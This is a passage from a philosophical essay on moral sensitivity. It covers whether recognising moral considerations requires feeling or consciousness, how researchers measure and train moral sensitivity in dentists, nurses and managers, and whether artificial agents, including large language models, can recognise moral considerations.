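These chapters are good evidence that Huck isn't reliably sensitive to Jim's humanity, but weaker evidence about the moment with the slave hunters, because a person can recognise a consideration one day and miss it the next. Holton also thinks Twain stopped portraying Huck's psychology carefully at this point, and many literary scholars read the episode as an allegory of American race relations after the Civil War.

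Twain's own childhood offers a more convincing example than Huck's. Holton quotes Twain's recollection of seeing a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. Twain was ten and had never heard anyone question slavery. He believed the man had a right to kill his slave, yet the act seemed to him "a pitiful thing and somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. If he remembered this correctly about fifty years later, he had consciously recognised a moral consideration that his principles excluded.

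Recognising a moral consideration doesn't require a person to explain why it matters, to have principles that support it, or to know which standard they are applying. Cecchini argues that Huck Finn cares about friendship or human rights without being aware of these as standards. But Huck could still be aware that betraying Jim would be bad. In realistic cases, people who respond to a moral consideration are usually at least aware that something counts against what they were about to do.

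### Semler's nonconscious moral agent

The people in these examples all have feelings, even if they aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms have no feelings, and called them "moral zombies". She holds that an agent can't be autonomous or respond to reasons without sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In her view, a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but needn't have felt every kind of pain.

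Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, using the example of an imagined robot that lacks it but meets every other requirement. Semler assumes that the robot needs access consciousness, then considers whether each of four capacities also requires phenomenal consciousness.

The first is action, and to act for reasons the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, and this belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a whiteboard marker without feeling any longing, and can intend to raise her arm without the intention having a feel of its own. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

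The traveller and the teacher are conscious, so these examples don't prove that a being without any feelings could have beliefs and desires. Semler can appeal to the leading theories of belief, which define beliefs by what they represent, how they fit with behaviour or what they cause. It is harder to show that such a being could have desires. The teacher wants the marker in order to teach, and perhaps wants to teach because of something that ultimately feels worthwhile. Semler doubts that this feeling would be part of the desire for the marker, but the teacher might have no goals without it.

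Moral agents also need moral concepts. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it properly, so people can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Pain is a harder example because how it feels seems central to it. But people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when they think about others. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour.

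The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares the concept of wrongness with that of red. A blind person with a device that identified frequencies of light could draw many conclusions about colours but, he thinks, would not grasp how they affect people's moods. Semler replies that the blind person could learn that blue makes people calm, and that she has the concept of red even if she lacks part of what sighted people know about it. The example also favours Semler because the device would let the blind person pick out red objects as reliably as anyone else, and moral sensitivity is likewise an ability to pick things out.

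Responsiveness to moral reasons is the capacity closest to moral sensitivity. Semler divides it into noticing morally relevant features, treating them as reasons and adjusting one's decisions to them. The first two amount to recognising a moral consideration. People can do both without any relevant feeling, by reading a description or listening to someone else. Semler is a pluralist about how an agent gets this information, and thinks it matters only whether the agent gets it.

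Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler answers that agents usually feel this pull but don't have to. If we discovered that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of subtle moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This reply is convincing as far as recognition goes, because her decisions would be very hard to explain if she hadn't recognised what was at stake.

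Semler's last capacity is moral understanding. Hills describes six abilities involved in it, such as following an explanation and applying it to a similar case, without mentioning feeling. A more serious objection is that understanding also requires some experience of suffering. Semler points out that ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine how an octopus feels. Véliz could reply that all these people have felt some pain themselves. Semler admits that the case is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks Véliz's side to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

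Pain may be bad because of how it feels. If so, a robot that couldn't know how pain feels wouldn't grasp why pain is bad, even if it knew that people will give up a great deal to make it stop. The robot would be rather like Eleanor, who knows that eating meat is wrong because Mary told her, but can't say much about why. This is a reasonable argument for Véliz's side about moral understanding, but a weaker one about moral sensitivity, since the robot could still detect that someone was in pain, judge roughly how bad the pain was from what they said and did, and count it against an action.

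Semler then considers two objections to the view as a whole. One is that people are motivated to act morally by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, so some moral motivation must be independent of feeling. This doesn't follow, because a man who comforts a crying child out of sympathy isn't doing it to feel better, yet he might not have done it if he had felt nothing. The account of desire as a state that combines with belief to produce action gives Semler a better reply. If that account is right, the robot could want other people to be well off. If it is wrong, the robot would lack motivation, but Rest's model separates motivation from sensitivity.

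The other objection is that Semler has weakened the idea of moral agency. Semler answers that the robot can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Critics who say that only conscious actions count must explain why, and they risk excluding many things people do without thinking. Semler accepts that philosophers who base responsibility on emotion will remain unconvinced.

Semler also appeals to zombies, which by definition would use moral concepts just as humans do. This argument can't persuade someone who thinks that anything built to work exactly like a human would have feelings. The other arguments don't depend on zombies, and they make a good case that recognising moral considerations doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, though the case about full moral agency is less secure. They show only what is possible in principle, and Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial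 Moral Agency* that existing AI systems are not moral agents.

### A different answer for each route

A pluralist about moral sensitivity can go further and ask what kind of consciousness each route requires.

On the propositional route, Ruth can apply the concept of a promise to her records without feeling anything about it, but her beliefs must be available for reasoning. If her memory of the conversation in March were not available when she checked the rota, she would not find the conflict. This route therefore seems to need access consciousness, or something close to it, but not phenomenal consciousness.

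The situational route depends on attention, which can operate without awareness. In 1999 Robert Kentridge and colleagues tested a man with blindsight and found that attending to a place in the blind part of his visual field helped him respond to things that appeared there, although he didn't consciously see them. Ian Phillips has since argued that people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision that they don't trust, so the man may have been dimly aware of what he was attending to. Either way, Ruth's task in the meeting is much harder than responding to a simple visual target, because she has to connect a name missing from a list with something her colleague said about the rota. If Levy is right that consciousness brings together information from separate systems, Ruth might begin to notice the missing name without awareness, but she would probably need access consciousness to grasp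 what it meant.

The affective route is the most controversial, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether an emotion can be unfelt. In 1884 William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, which would make an unfelt emotion impossible. Although Sigmund Freud believed in unconscious wishes, he also thought that people must be aware of their emotions. But if fear is mainly an appraisal of something as dangerous and a readiness to escape, it might sometimes occur without being felt.

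Experiments give some support to the second view. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people faces too briefly for them to see consciously, and then offered them a drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt. Something like a positive or negative reaction had affected their behaviour. It is less clear that this was an emotion, since it wasn't about anything in particular, whereas Ruth's unease is about Sam.

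An unfelt emotion is also different from one that a person feels but misinterprets. Cecchini quotes John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner's account of "aversive racism", in which white Americans who sincerely believe in equality have negative feelings about black people that they are unaware of or try to dissociate from their self-image. A man with such feelings might notice his discomfort during an interview and blame it on the heat of the room. Similarly, Ruth might blame her unease on too much coffee. In both examples the feeling is phenomenally conscious, but its connection to its target isn't available for reasoning.

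If emotions can be unfelt, the affective route might work in a being that feels nothing. If they can't, such a being may still have the other two routes. But Hutcheson held that people detect moral qualities only through feeling. If that is true of all moral recognition, and feeling requires phenomenal consciousness, then nothing without phenomenal consciousness can be morally sensitive.

A pluralist can say that how seriously an agent is limited by lacking the affective route depends on what the other routes can do. Suppose again that three routes independently catch a moral consideration with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and so catch 88 per cent between them. An agent without the affective route will still catch 80 per cent if that route is the weakest of the three, and 70 per cent if it is the best. But these figures hold only if every route can catch every kind of consideration.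 It took horror to change Tolstoy's mind about executions, and an agent that could not feel horror might go on missing such considerations until someone else pointed them out.

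## Measuring and cultivating moral sensitivity in people

People can't list the considerations they have missed, so asking them how morally sensitive they are is a poor measure of their sensitivity. Most researchers have instead shown people a case and counted what they noticed. What researchers count depends on how they define moral sensitivity.

### Jordan's three definitions

Jordan sorted the published tests by whether they defined moral sensitivity as recognition alone or also required an emotional response or a sense of importance. Who counts as sensitive can depend on the definition. Suppose three managers read an account of Ruth's rota meeting, list the moral problems they see, and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. Nadia lists the promise, Sam's silence and the missing colleague, but rates each 2 and feels nothing. Owen lists the promise and the missing colleague, rates both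 5, and stays calm. Bea lists only Sam's silence, rates it 4, and is upset on Sam's behalf.

| Manager | Problems noticed | Total importance | Emotional response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 3 | 6 | None |
| Owen | 2 | 10 | None |
| Bea | 1 | 4 | Strong |

Nadia is the most sensitive if only recognition counts, and Owen is if importance counts too. If sensitivity requires an emotional response, only Bea is sensitive at all.

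Researchers who include importance in measures of moral sensitivity argue that people who think an issue doesn't matter drop it before they reach a decision. This is plausible, but a low rating doesn't show why someone gave it. Nadia may have given a rating of 2 because she thinks a promise about weekends is trivial, in which case she has misunderstood the consideration. Or she may take the promise seriously but care more about finishing the rota, which is a problem of motivation, a separate component in Rest's model.

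Tests based on the emotional definition have a different problem, because many don't measure what the participant feels. The best-known example comes from dentistry.

### Testing people with cases

In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, a student observes a professional interaction and then takes over the dentist's role. The student says what they would recommend and why, and what the patient is concerned about. Raters score how well the answers recognise issues such as whether the patient is competent to decide, can afford the treatment, and understands the state of their health. Jordan places this test under the emotional definition, but a student who mentioned all these issues without feeling anything should still score well.

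The test is one of the more rigorous measures of moral sensitivity. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.87, and when students took the test twice, about two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.69 on average. Third-year students did better than first-years, and teachers could distinguish sensitivity from technical and social skill. Scores correlated only modestly with moral judgement scores, sharing about 26 per cent of their variance among first-years and about 6 per cent among third-years.

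Dental students know that the test is about ethics, which makes it easier in one respect. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez distinguishes moral perception, which is realising that a situation raises a moral issue, from moral interpretation, which is working out what the issue involves. Someone who already knows that a case contains ethical problems can skip the first step and start looking for them. If a friend asked Ruth what was ethically wrong with her meeting, she might well notice that a name was missing from the invitation, but she could still have overlooked it when she was only trying to book a room.

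Other researchers hide the purpose of their tests. Rebecca Ann Lind and colleagues showed 111 people a television news story about a hit-and-run accident and then interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of television news. On average, viewers mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the reporting and fewer than 2 of the 6 groups it affected. This method is closer to everyday conditions, but some viewers may have noticed issues they didn't think worth mentioning. Hiding the purpose probably makes people look less sensitive than they are, and announcing it makes them look more sensitive.

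The form of the case also affects which routes a test can measure. A written case that includes the sentence "Sam has gone quiet" points out something Ruth would otherwise have to notice herself. The Racial Ethical Sensitivity Test uses five videos, each containing five to nine issues, so participants have to pick some of them up from what people say and do. This makes video a better test of the situational and affective routes, although it still directs the viewer's attention to the right room at the right moment.

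Researchers also need a list of correct answers, which they usually take from experts or a professional code. Jordan illustrates the weakness of codes with the recall coordinator at Ford, who noted that his vote had met both professional standards and the law. A test based only on those standards could have missed any problem with his vote. A person who notices something the experts overlooked may also get no credit. This is a serious limitation because people need moral sensitivity in new situations.

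Scores also depend on the choice of case. In one study, medical students found more of the ethical issues in a case about a man with HIV than in cases about infertility counselling and delirium. Jordan suggests this was because the consequences were more serious for the man with HIV. If so, a test made up of dramatic cases would be a poor measure of whether someone would notice a quiet colleague.

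### The Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire

The most widely used instrument in nursing, the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, uses statements instead of cases. Nurses rate how far they agree with each statement, and a higher total is supposed to mean greater sensitivity. Kim Lützén and colleagues developed the questionnaire in 1994 with 30 statements and published a nine-statement version in 2006. *Moral sensitivity of nursing students* (Jiménez-Herrera, Font-Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of the short version. One statement is about having a very good ability to sense when a patient isn't getting good care, and another is about finding it very difficult to deal with one's feelings when a patient is suffering.

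Both statements are questionable measures of sensitivity. A nurse who often overlooks poor care may believe that she never does, because she doesn't know about the cases she missed. The statement about suffering belongs to a group called "moral burden". *Latent profiles and influencing factors of missed nursing care among ICU nurses* describes this burden as the distress and awareness that arise when nurses recognise ethical challenges and feel unable to address them fully. A nurse who moved to a better-staffed ward might therefore score lower while noticing just as much as before.

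Researchers have also disagreed about how many things the questionnaire measures. They study this with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items on which people's answers rise and fall together. Each group may reflect a separate underlying trait, or factor. Lützén and colleagues reported six factors in the original questionnaire. Later versions have had two to eight, according to *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2024).

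Kuilman, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Re-assessing the validity of the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire (MSQ)*, gave the questionnaire's 30 statements to 155 Dutch nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Only 11 formed clear groups. Seven expressed a paternalistic attitude, such as acting on medical knowledge even if the patient protests. The other four expressed what the researchers called a deliberate attitude, which involves respect for patients and a relationship with them. The two groups were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

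Neither group was correlated with moral judgement (−0.04 and 0.00). Kuilman and colleagues conclude that the deliberate items reflect an attitude towards moral dialogue and not sensitivity to the patient's moral issues. If they are right, the low correlations are weak evidence that moral sensitivity and judgement are separate.

The nine-statement version has similar problems. The three factors that Lützén's group proposed were a poor fit for the answers of 751 nursing students in Catalonia. Two factors fitted much better, but Jiménez-Herrera and colleagues found and tested them using the same students' answers, which makes a good fit more likely.

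These results give little support to pluralism about moral sensitivity. The factors don't correspond to the propositional, situational and affective routes, and they vary from one version of the questionnaire to the next. They show that the questionnaire measures more than one thing, but moral sensitivity could still be a single ability.

### What Cronbach's alpha leaves open

Researchers often defend a total score by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people respond to the items in a test. It compares the variance (the spread) of the total scores with the variances of the individual items. If people who do well on one item tend to do well on others, the totals are more spread out than they would be if the items were unrelated. For a test with *k* items:

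α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Researchers usually regard an alpha of 0.7 or more as acceptable. But a test can reach this level even if it measures several unrelated abilities. Suppose a test has 18 items in three blocks of six. Any two items in the same block correlate at 0.5, and items in different blocks don't correlate at all. The calculation is then as follows:

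1. Give every item a variance of 1, so that the item variances add up to 18.
2. Each block contains 15 pairs of items, which makes 45 correlated pairs. Each pair adds twice its correlation, or 1, to the variance of the total, which is therefore 18 + 45 = 63.
3. Alpha is 18/17 × (1 − 18/63), or about 0.76.

The test passes, although someone's score on one block wouldn't help predict their score on another. Lengthening each block to 12 items, with the same correlations, would raise alpha to 0.87 and hide the problem further. A low alpha doesn't rule out a single ability either. If four items all measured one ability but correlated with each other at only 0.2, alpha would be 0.5.

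Something similar happens with real questionnaires. *Moral courage and its influencing factor among oncology specialist nurses* reports an alpha of 0.82 for the Chinese version of the nine statements, yet factor analysis divides them into two factors. The two attitudes that Kuilman and colleagues identified each had an alpha of 0.70. If the items within each group were equally variable and equally correlated, combining the two unrelated groups would still produce an alpha of about 0.63.

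For the dental test, Jordan reports alphas of 0.61 for first-year students and 0.78 for third-years, but no factor analysis. These figures are compatible with one ability or with several.

Factor analysis can also support the view that moral sensitivity is a single faculty. Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2021), in *Moral sensitivity in business*, asked German and Swiss employees to imagine advising a company on problems such as a late job application from a client's son. After each case, participants rated how important it was to consider each of eight values. Four were moral (fairness, loyalty, respect and avoiding harm) and four concerned business, such as profitability. The ratings of the moral values formed one factor, and those of the business values formed another. The two factors were positively related, with correlations of about 0.3, so participants who gave more weight to business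 values also tended to give more weight to moral ones.

This is some evidence that people who take one moral value seriously tend to take others seriously too. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because the researchers supplied the list of values. An employee who would never have thought of the other applicants could still rate fairness as very important after seeing it on the list. The study also presented every value in the same written form, so it could not show whether people recognise some considerations by feeling and others by principle.

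### Equal totals and different profiles

Suppose that the three blocks of the 18-item test correspond to the three routes, and that people get one point for each consideration they recognise. Two managers, Lena and Omar, each score 12:

| Manager | Propositional | Situational | Affective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Omar | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose they do as well at work as in the test. In an office that handles contracts, 12 moral considerations might arise in a month, of which 8 call for the propositional route and 2 for each of the other two. Lena would recognise about 10 of the 12 and Omar only 6. In a team that supports bereaved customers, 8 of the 12 might call for the affective route, and the results would be reversed. Their employer couldn't tell from their totals where to put each manager or which course to send each one on.

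Even for people in general, the total would be a poor guide to each route. If the blocks are uncorrelated and vary equally, the total accounts for only a third of the variation in each one.

Total scores on the nursing questionnaire can hide differences in the same way. *Moral Sensitivity and Emotional Intelligence in Intensive Care Unit Nurses* classes totals from 32 to 43 as medium sensitivity. One nurse could score 30 on the five items about strength and responsibility and 10 on the four about burden, while another scored 16 and 24. Both would total 40, but the first would be sure of her ability and rarely troubled, while the second would be overwhelmed. The same training is unlikely to suit both.

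### Formosa's seven aspects

Formosa searches Kant's writings for advice on how to train each of the seven aspects of moral sensitivity. Kant didn't group these aspects together himself, and Formosa adds modern ideas where Kant had little to offer, especially on bias and cultural difference.

| Aspect | Ways to train it |
|---|---|
| Reading and expressing emotion | Turn attention away from overpowering feelings; practise helping people cheerfully |
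| Taking others' perspectives | Talk openly with many kinds of people; make use of literature and art |
| Connecting to others | Develop an interest in the good of people everywhere |
| Working with group differences | Practise courtesy, tolerance and disagreeing without quarrelling |
| Preventing bias | Look for examples that contradict stereotypes; have respectful contact with people from stereotyped groups |
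| Generating interpretations and options | Give others the benefit of the doubt; study people who found imaginative solutions |
| Identifying consequences | Learn from past cases; consider how an action will look to those it affects |

The last aspect includes effects that a well-meaning person could easily overlook. Kant warned that receiving help can be humiliating, and advised benefactors to act as if the recipient were honouring them by accepting it. If Ruth announced at the meeting that she had rescued Sam's weekends, she would keep her promise but might embarrass Sam.

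Some of the advice has risks. Turning attention away from a strong feeling may stop Ruth's anger from distorting what she sees, but it could also teach her to ignore the unease that alerts her to Sam. The recall coordinator's "muting of emotion" illustrates this risk. Giving people the benefit of the doubt helps Ruth avoid unjust suspicions, but if she always does it, she may explain away a colleague's bullying. Formosa allows for exceptions, but the rule alone can't give a learner the judgement to know when to make them.

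### Teaching concepts and rules

The propositional route is the easiest to teach, because a teacher can explain a concept and give examples. A course for managers could cover promises, consent and harassment. It could also teach rules of salience like those Herman describes, such as checking any new plan against earlier commitments.

People who learn more about their profession don't necessarily notice more moral issues. In a study of 281 medical students that Jordan describes, second-years identified the most ethical issues, and third-years identified no more than first-years. The number of technical medical issues students identified was higher in each successive year. The study compared different students in each year, so it doesn't prove that anyone became less sensitive. But the results fit the idea that learning to look for technical details can make students overlook moral ones.

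According to Bebeau, in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, moral judgement levels off during professional school unless students are taught some ethics. Bebeau adds that testing judgement alone ignores other important aspects of ethical development.

Ethics teaching doesn't guarantee greater sensitivity either. In a study of market researchers, John Sparks and Shelby Hunt found that those with more formal ethics education scored lower. The courses may have taught them to expect only textbook problems, or people who took such courses may have differed in other ways, but we can't tell which from a comparison of this kind.

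### Practising with cases and novels

Training for the situational route has to give people practice in noticing. A teacher might play a recording of a meeting without saying what is wrong with it, ask students what they noticed, and point out what they missed. The next recording needs to be of a different meeting, because otherwise students may learn only the answers to the first one.

Many hospitals use a related method called moral case deliberation, in which staff discuss a difficult case from their own work with the help of a trained facilitator. *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action* presents a questionnaire for assessing its results. Staff rate themselves on statements such as "I recognize a situation as being ethically difficult" and on their awareness of others' perspectives. These discussions may well improve moral interpretation in Narvaez's sense, but they give less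 practice in moral perception, because someone has already noticed that the case is difficult and brought it to the group.

How a teacher presents a case also matters. Weaver (2005), in *Analysis of the Concept of Ethical Sensitivity*, concludes that ethical sensitivity depends on exposure to cues of suffering and vulnerability. If so, a nurse who practises only on typed summaries may learn to reason about frightened patients without learning to recognise them by sight.

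In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argues that reading novels, especially those of Henry James, is another kind of practice, which can develop attention to particular people and circumstances in a way that abstract moral philosophy can't. A reader of James has to work out from a pause or a change of tone what one character has understood about another. Her proposal fits the uncodifiability argument, because the reader practises judging details that no rule picks out in advance.

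It is easier to notice what matters in a novel than in life, though. James chose every detail, so the reader knows that a pause probably means something. Ruth has to pick out Sam's silence from the noise of the projector, the late arrivals and the argument about biscuits. She also has a rota to finish, whereas a reader can stop and think. Novels may therefore be better for teaching people to understand what they have noticed than for teaching them to notice it.

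### Educating feeling

For the affective route, the oldest advice is habituation, which means acquiring a disposition by repeatedly acting in the right way. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just actions. Formosa quotes Kant's similar view that people who help others will gradually come to love them. On this advice, Ruth should ask her team members how they are and help where she can, even if she doesn't yet feel concerned about them, and expect the concern to follow.

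Perspective-taking is a more direct method. Before Ruth announces the rota, she could imagine reading it as Sam, who may already have told his family that he will be free. The study of German and Swiss employees gives some support to the idea that concern for others helps. Among 599 of them, empathic concern strongly predicted moral sensitivity, with a standardised coefficient of 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. Judging a decision outrageous or shameful did not predict moral sensitivity once the researchers accounted for empathic concern (−0.03).

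The strong relation between empathic concern and moral sensitivity in these figures may reflect an overlap between the two measures. Schmocker and colleagues measured empathic concern with statements about the same cases, such as whether hiring someone through personal contacts made participants want to protect the other applicants. People who agreed had already recognised that the other applicants might suffer an injustice. The researchers also measured everything in one session, so they can't tell whether making people more concerned would make them more sensitive. Sparks and Hunt, who measured empathy separately from their marketing case, found no significant relation.

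A person who cares about someone can also learn to overlook others. If Ruth practises only by imagining Sam's disappointment, she may become more alert to Sam and less alert to whoever has to take his shifts. Formosa's emphasis on taking many different people's perspectives is a sensible precaution against this.

### What training studies have found

The strongest evidence would come from controlled studies, in which researchers test people before and after a course and compare them with others who didn't take it. Henriikka Clarkeburn did this with third-year science students. They read about a plan to genetically modify animals for medical research and listed three questions that people should discuss before deciding. After at least three weeks, students who had taken an ethics course listed no more questions than the others, but their answers showed a greater improvement in moral sensitivity.

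This result is encouraging for the course. But Jordan notes that many students in the comparison group also improved or got worse without any teaching, and Clarkeburn acknowledged that factors other than moral sensitivity affected the test scores. For example, a student who was tired on one of the two test days might appear to have gained or lost moral sensitivity.

Liisa Myyry and Klaus Helkama tested the moral sensitivity of social psychology students with a case about placing a child in foster care. Over three to five months, the scores of 50 students who took an ethics course did not change significantly, while those of students who didn't take it fell. But only six students were in the second group, so the comparison is weak evidence that the course helped, and 22 per cent of those who took the course got worse. Scores tended to fall among students who valued benevolence highly, contrary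 to what the researchers expected. This is a further reason to doubt that caring about others is enough to make someone notice more.

Better questionnaires would solve these problems only if researchers knew how the scores responded to change. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of 11 instruments for nurses and found that none had tested responsiveness, meaning whether a score changes when the ability it measures changes. They recommended only two of the instruments, both of which need further testing. A person may also score as sensitive on one instrument but not on another. *The development and validation of the Ethical Sensitivity Questionnaire for Nursing Students* reports no significant relation between total scores on the new questionnaire and those on a Japanese version of Lützén's.

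Self-ratings are especially hard to interpret after training. *Effect of Ethics Seminar on Moral Sensitivity and Ethical Behavior* assesses a seminar by giving nurses the nine-statement questionnaire and asking which of eight kinds of wrongdoing they would have to report. Nurses could learn the right answers about reporting from a seminar without becoming any quicker to notice wrongdoing on the ward. Questionnaire scores could also fall when a seminar works, because a nurse who discovers how often she has overlooked poor care may become more alert to it but less willing to rate her ability to sense it as very good.

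### Whether training one route improves the others

Even with a good test, researchers who reported only a total score could not show whether moral sensitivity is one faculty or several. Suppose one course raises scores on the propositional block of the 18-item test by 0.6 standard deviations and leaves the other two blocks unchanged, while another course raises all three by 0.2. Both would raise the average total by about 0.35 standard deviations, so the published effect would be the same, even though the first course would have trained one route and the second might have trained something that all three share.

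A better experiment would randomly assign people to practise one route and then test them on all three, without telling them that the tests were about ethics. One group might learn to check plans against commitments, another to notice who was missing from meetings, and another to respond to signs of distress. A fourth group would practise an equally demanding task unrelated to morality, such as finding errors in accounts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, compared with 56 in the whole of Myyry and Helkama's study.

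If each group improved only on the route it had practised, that would support the pluralists' claim that different kinds of practice improve different routes. This evidence would be stronger if the training had worked well, since a weak course might fail to improve the other routes only because it had little effect on anything.

If every kind of moral practice improved all three routes equally, a single mechanism would become more plausible. But the practice might instead have made people more careful in general, or more motivated to look for problems. The group that practised with accounts would help decide between these explanations. If its members also became better at noticing broken promises and quiet colleagues, the improvement would have come from a general ability, not a moral faculty.

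Training might also transfer in only one direction. Teaching people the concept of fair consultation might help them notice a missing colleague, while practice with lists of names might not improve their grasp of concepts. This would suggest that the situational route depends on the propositional one, as some replies to Hutton's objection imply. Alternatively, training one route might make another worse. A manager who has learnt to check every commitment might spend the meeting looking at her records and miss the expression on Sam's face.

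None of these results would count against functional unity, but they would affect how to teach moral sensitivity. Ruth could carry a card with three questions: what have I promised, who isn't here, and has anyone gone quiet? The card would probably improve her results on all three routes, because it uses a rule to direct her attention to people and their feelings. To find out whether her underlying abilities had also improved, someone would have to test her without the card, in a situation its questions didn't cover.

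## Whether an artificial agent can be morally sensitive

If feeling is only one of several ways of recognising moral considerations, an artificial system that feels nothing might still be morally sensitive to some degree. Graff has a different reason for doubt. He thinks artificial systems lack the background people rely on when they learn what matters. He is asking about systems he calls functionally moral, which reliably do the right thing in some range of situations, whether or not they have the intentions and responsibility of a full moral agent.

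### Graff's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is morally competent only if it would also do the right thing in new situations, and there are signs that it would do so through a reliable capacity and not by luck.
2. Competence across the whole of moral life requires moral sensitivity, which is uncodifiable, a practical skill and partly perceptual.
3. A system that follows rules is too rigid to have this skill.
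4. A system that learns from examples could extend them to new cases in indefinitely many ways. People extend moral examples in similar ways because they share a "form of life".
5. Artificial systems don't share it, so we can't be confident that they will extend the examples as we would.
6. So we can rely on artificial moral agents only in restricted domains.

The skill is practical in that someone can have it without being able to say how they use it. The philosophers Graff draws on compare it with translating a text or playing jazz. It is also partly perceptual, because people often recognise that something matters without working it out, as they recognise a friend's face.

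An obvious objection to the third premise is that people miss moral considerations too. Graff replies that a person who is shown what they overlooked may become more sensitive in general, whereas engineers can correct a rule-following system only by adding another rule, which fixes one mistake and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. This is a good reply if the system is purely rule-based.

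"Form of life", in the fourth premise, is Wittgenstein's term for the reactions, interests and practices that people share. Some of these are biological, such as looking where someone points. Others come from upbringing, such as knowing from a tone of voice that one has gone too far. When a child hits her sister, a parent tells her it was wrong and may also ask how she would feel if someone hit her. The child can follow the question because she knows what it is like to be hurt.

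Graff imagines a healthcare robot that has learnt from examples to stop a forgetful patient buying food that contains gluten, which makes him ill. A person would understand that the point was to prevent harm. The robot might have learnt only to react to anything that looks like bread, and so stop the patient buying gluten-free bread when shops started selling it. Image classifiers make mistakes like this. A change to a picture of a panda that is too slight for people to care about can lead a network to classify it as a gibbon.

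Graff accepts that a trained system could in principle act as well as a good person. He denies that we could know this in advance, because success on past cases doesn't show how the system will act in future ones. And if moral sensitivity is a "cluster of capacities", as he allows, the fifth premise could be true of some of those capacities and false of others.

### Language models and the human form of life

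Graff's objection to learning systems mainly concerns networks that learn from labels such as "this act is wrong". Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn differently. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The training text includes apologies, rebukes, excuses, advice columns and novels, so it contains many of the explanations that labels leave out. It also includes information about what gluten does and why people buy gluten-free bread, so a robot using such a model would be unlikely to confiscate the loaf.

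Correcting a system has also become easier. Graff wrote that we can't ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. Anyone can now ask a language model to do this, then test whether the correction carries over to a different case.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar says that the best models now appear to have the "morally-informed perception" that even basic moral skill requires, and that they probably reason about moral questions better than the median person. Until about the middle of 2022, he regarded most technical work on machine ethics as a waste of time because the systems were nowhere near having this ability. He is more cautious about whether current models act on the reasons they recognise, which is a question about moral competence as a whole.

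A defender of Graff could reply that reading about a form of life is different from living it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that models learn from "linguistic traces" of human practices without taking part in them in the embodied way people do. They describe Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which a very intelligent octopus intercepts the messages between two stranded people. It learns to predict what each will write and eventually impersonates one of them. The deception fails when a good answer depends on circumstances the octopus can't observe.

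The octopus's problem is partly a lack of information. A model can't learn from text how long Sam is usually silent in meetings, but a new manager wouldn't know either, and both could ask. Taking part in a practice also has consequences that reading about it doesn't. If Ruth breaks her promise, she has to work next week with someone who trusts her less. In training, a model gets ratings instead of such consequences, and learns from them what raters approve of. Like a manager who learns only from complaints, it may not learn which disapproval is justified.

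Graff says we judge people's moral competence partly by the reasons they give and how they respond to correction, and he thought artificial systems would lack these signs. Language models now give reasons and respond to correction fluently, but they have learnt from text how people who understand something talk, so these signs are weaker evidence of moral competence in a model than in a person. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind in such language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed systems with a transparent design, and proposes ten functional criteria instead, including sensitivity to context.

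Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and collaborators trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the moves it predicted. If researchers could similarly show that the robot's decisions depended on a representation of harm and not on the shape of bread, they would have some reason to trust the robot with a new product. But Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it reliably.

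The fifth premise is therefore too strong. Models have learned much of the human form of life second-hand, and we can judge them on more than their past record. Graff's worry is still reasonable for situations unlike anything in their training. Lazar shares it, having found that models' stated preferences were less coherent in less familiar cases.

### Fu's argument from language models

If a general learning system can pick up this much about morality from text, people may not need a special faculty to learn it. Fu develops this argument using a framework from Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, which divides moral cognition into acquiring norms and applying them. Acquiring a norm involves noticing signs that it exists and working out what it requires. Applying it involves storing it, detecting when it is relevant and being motivated to follow it.

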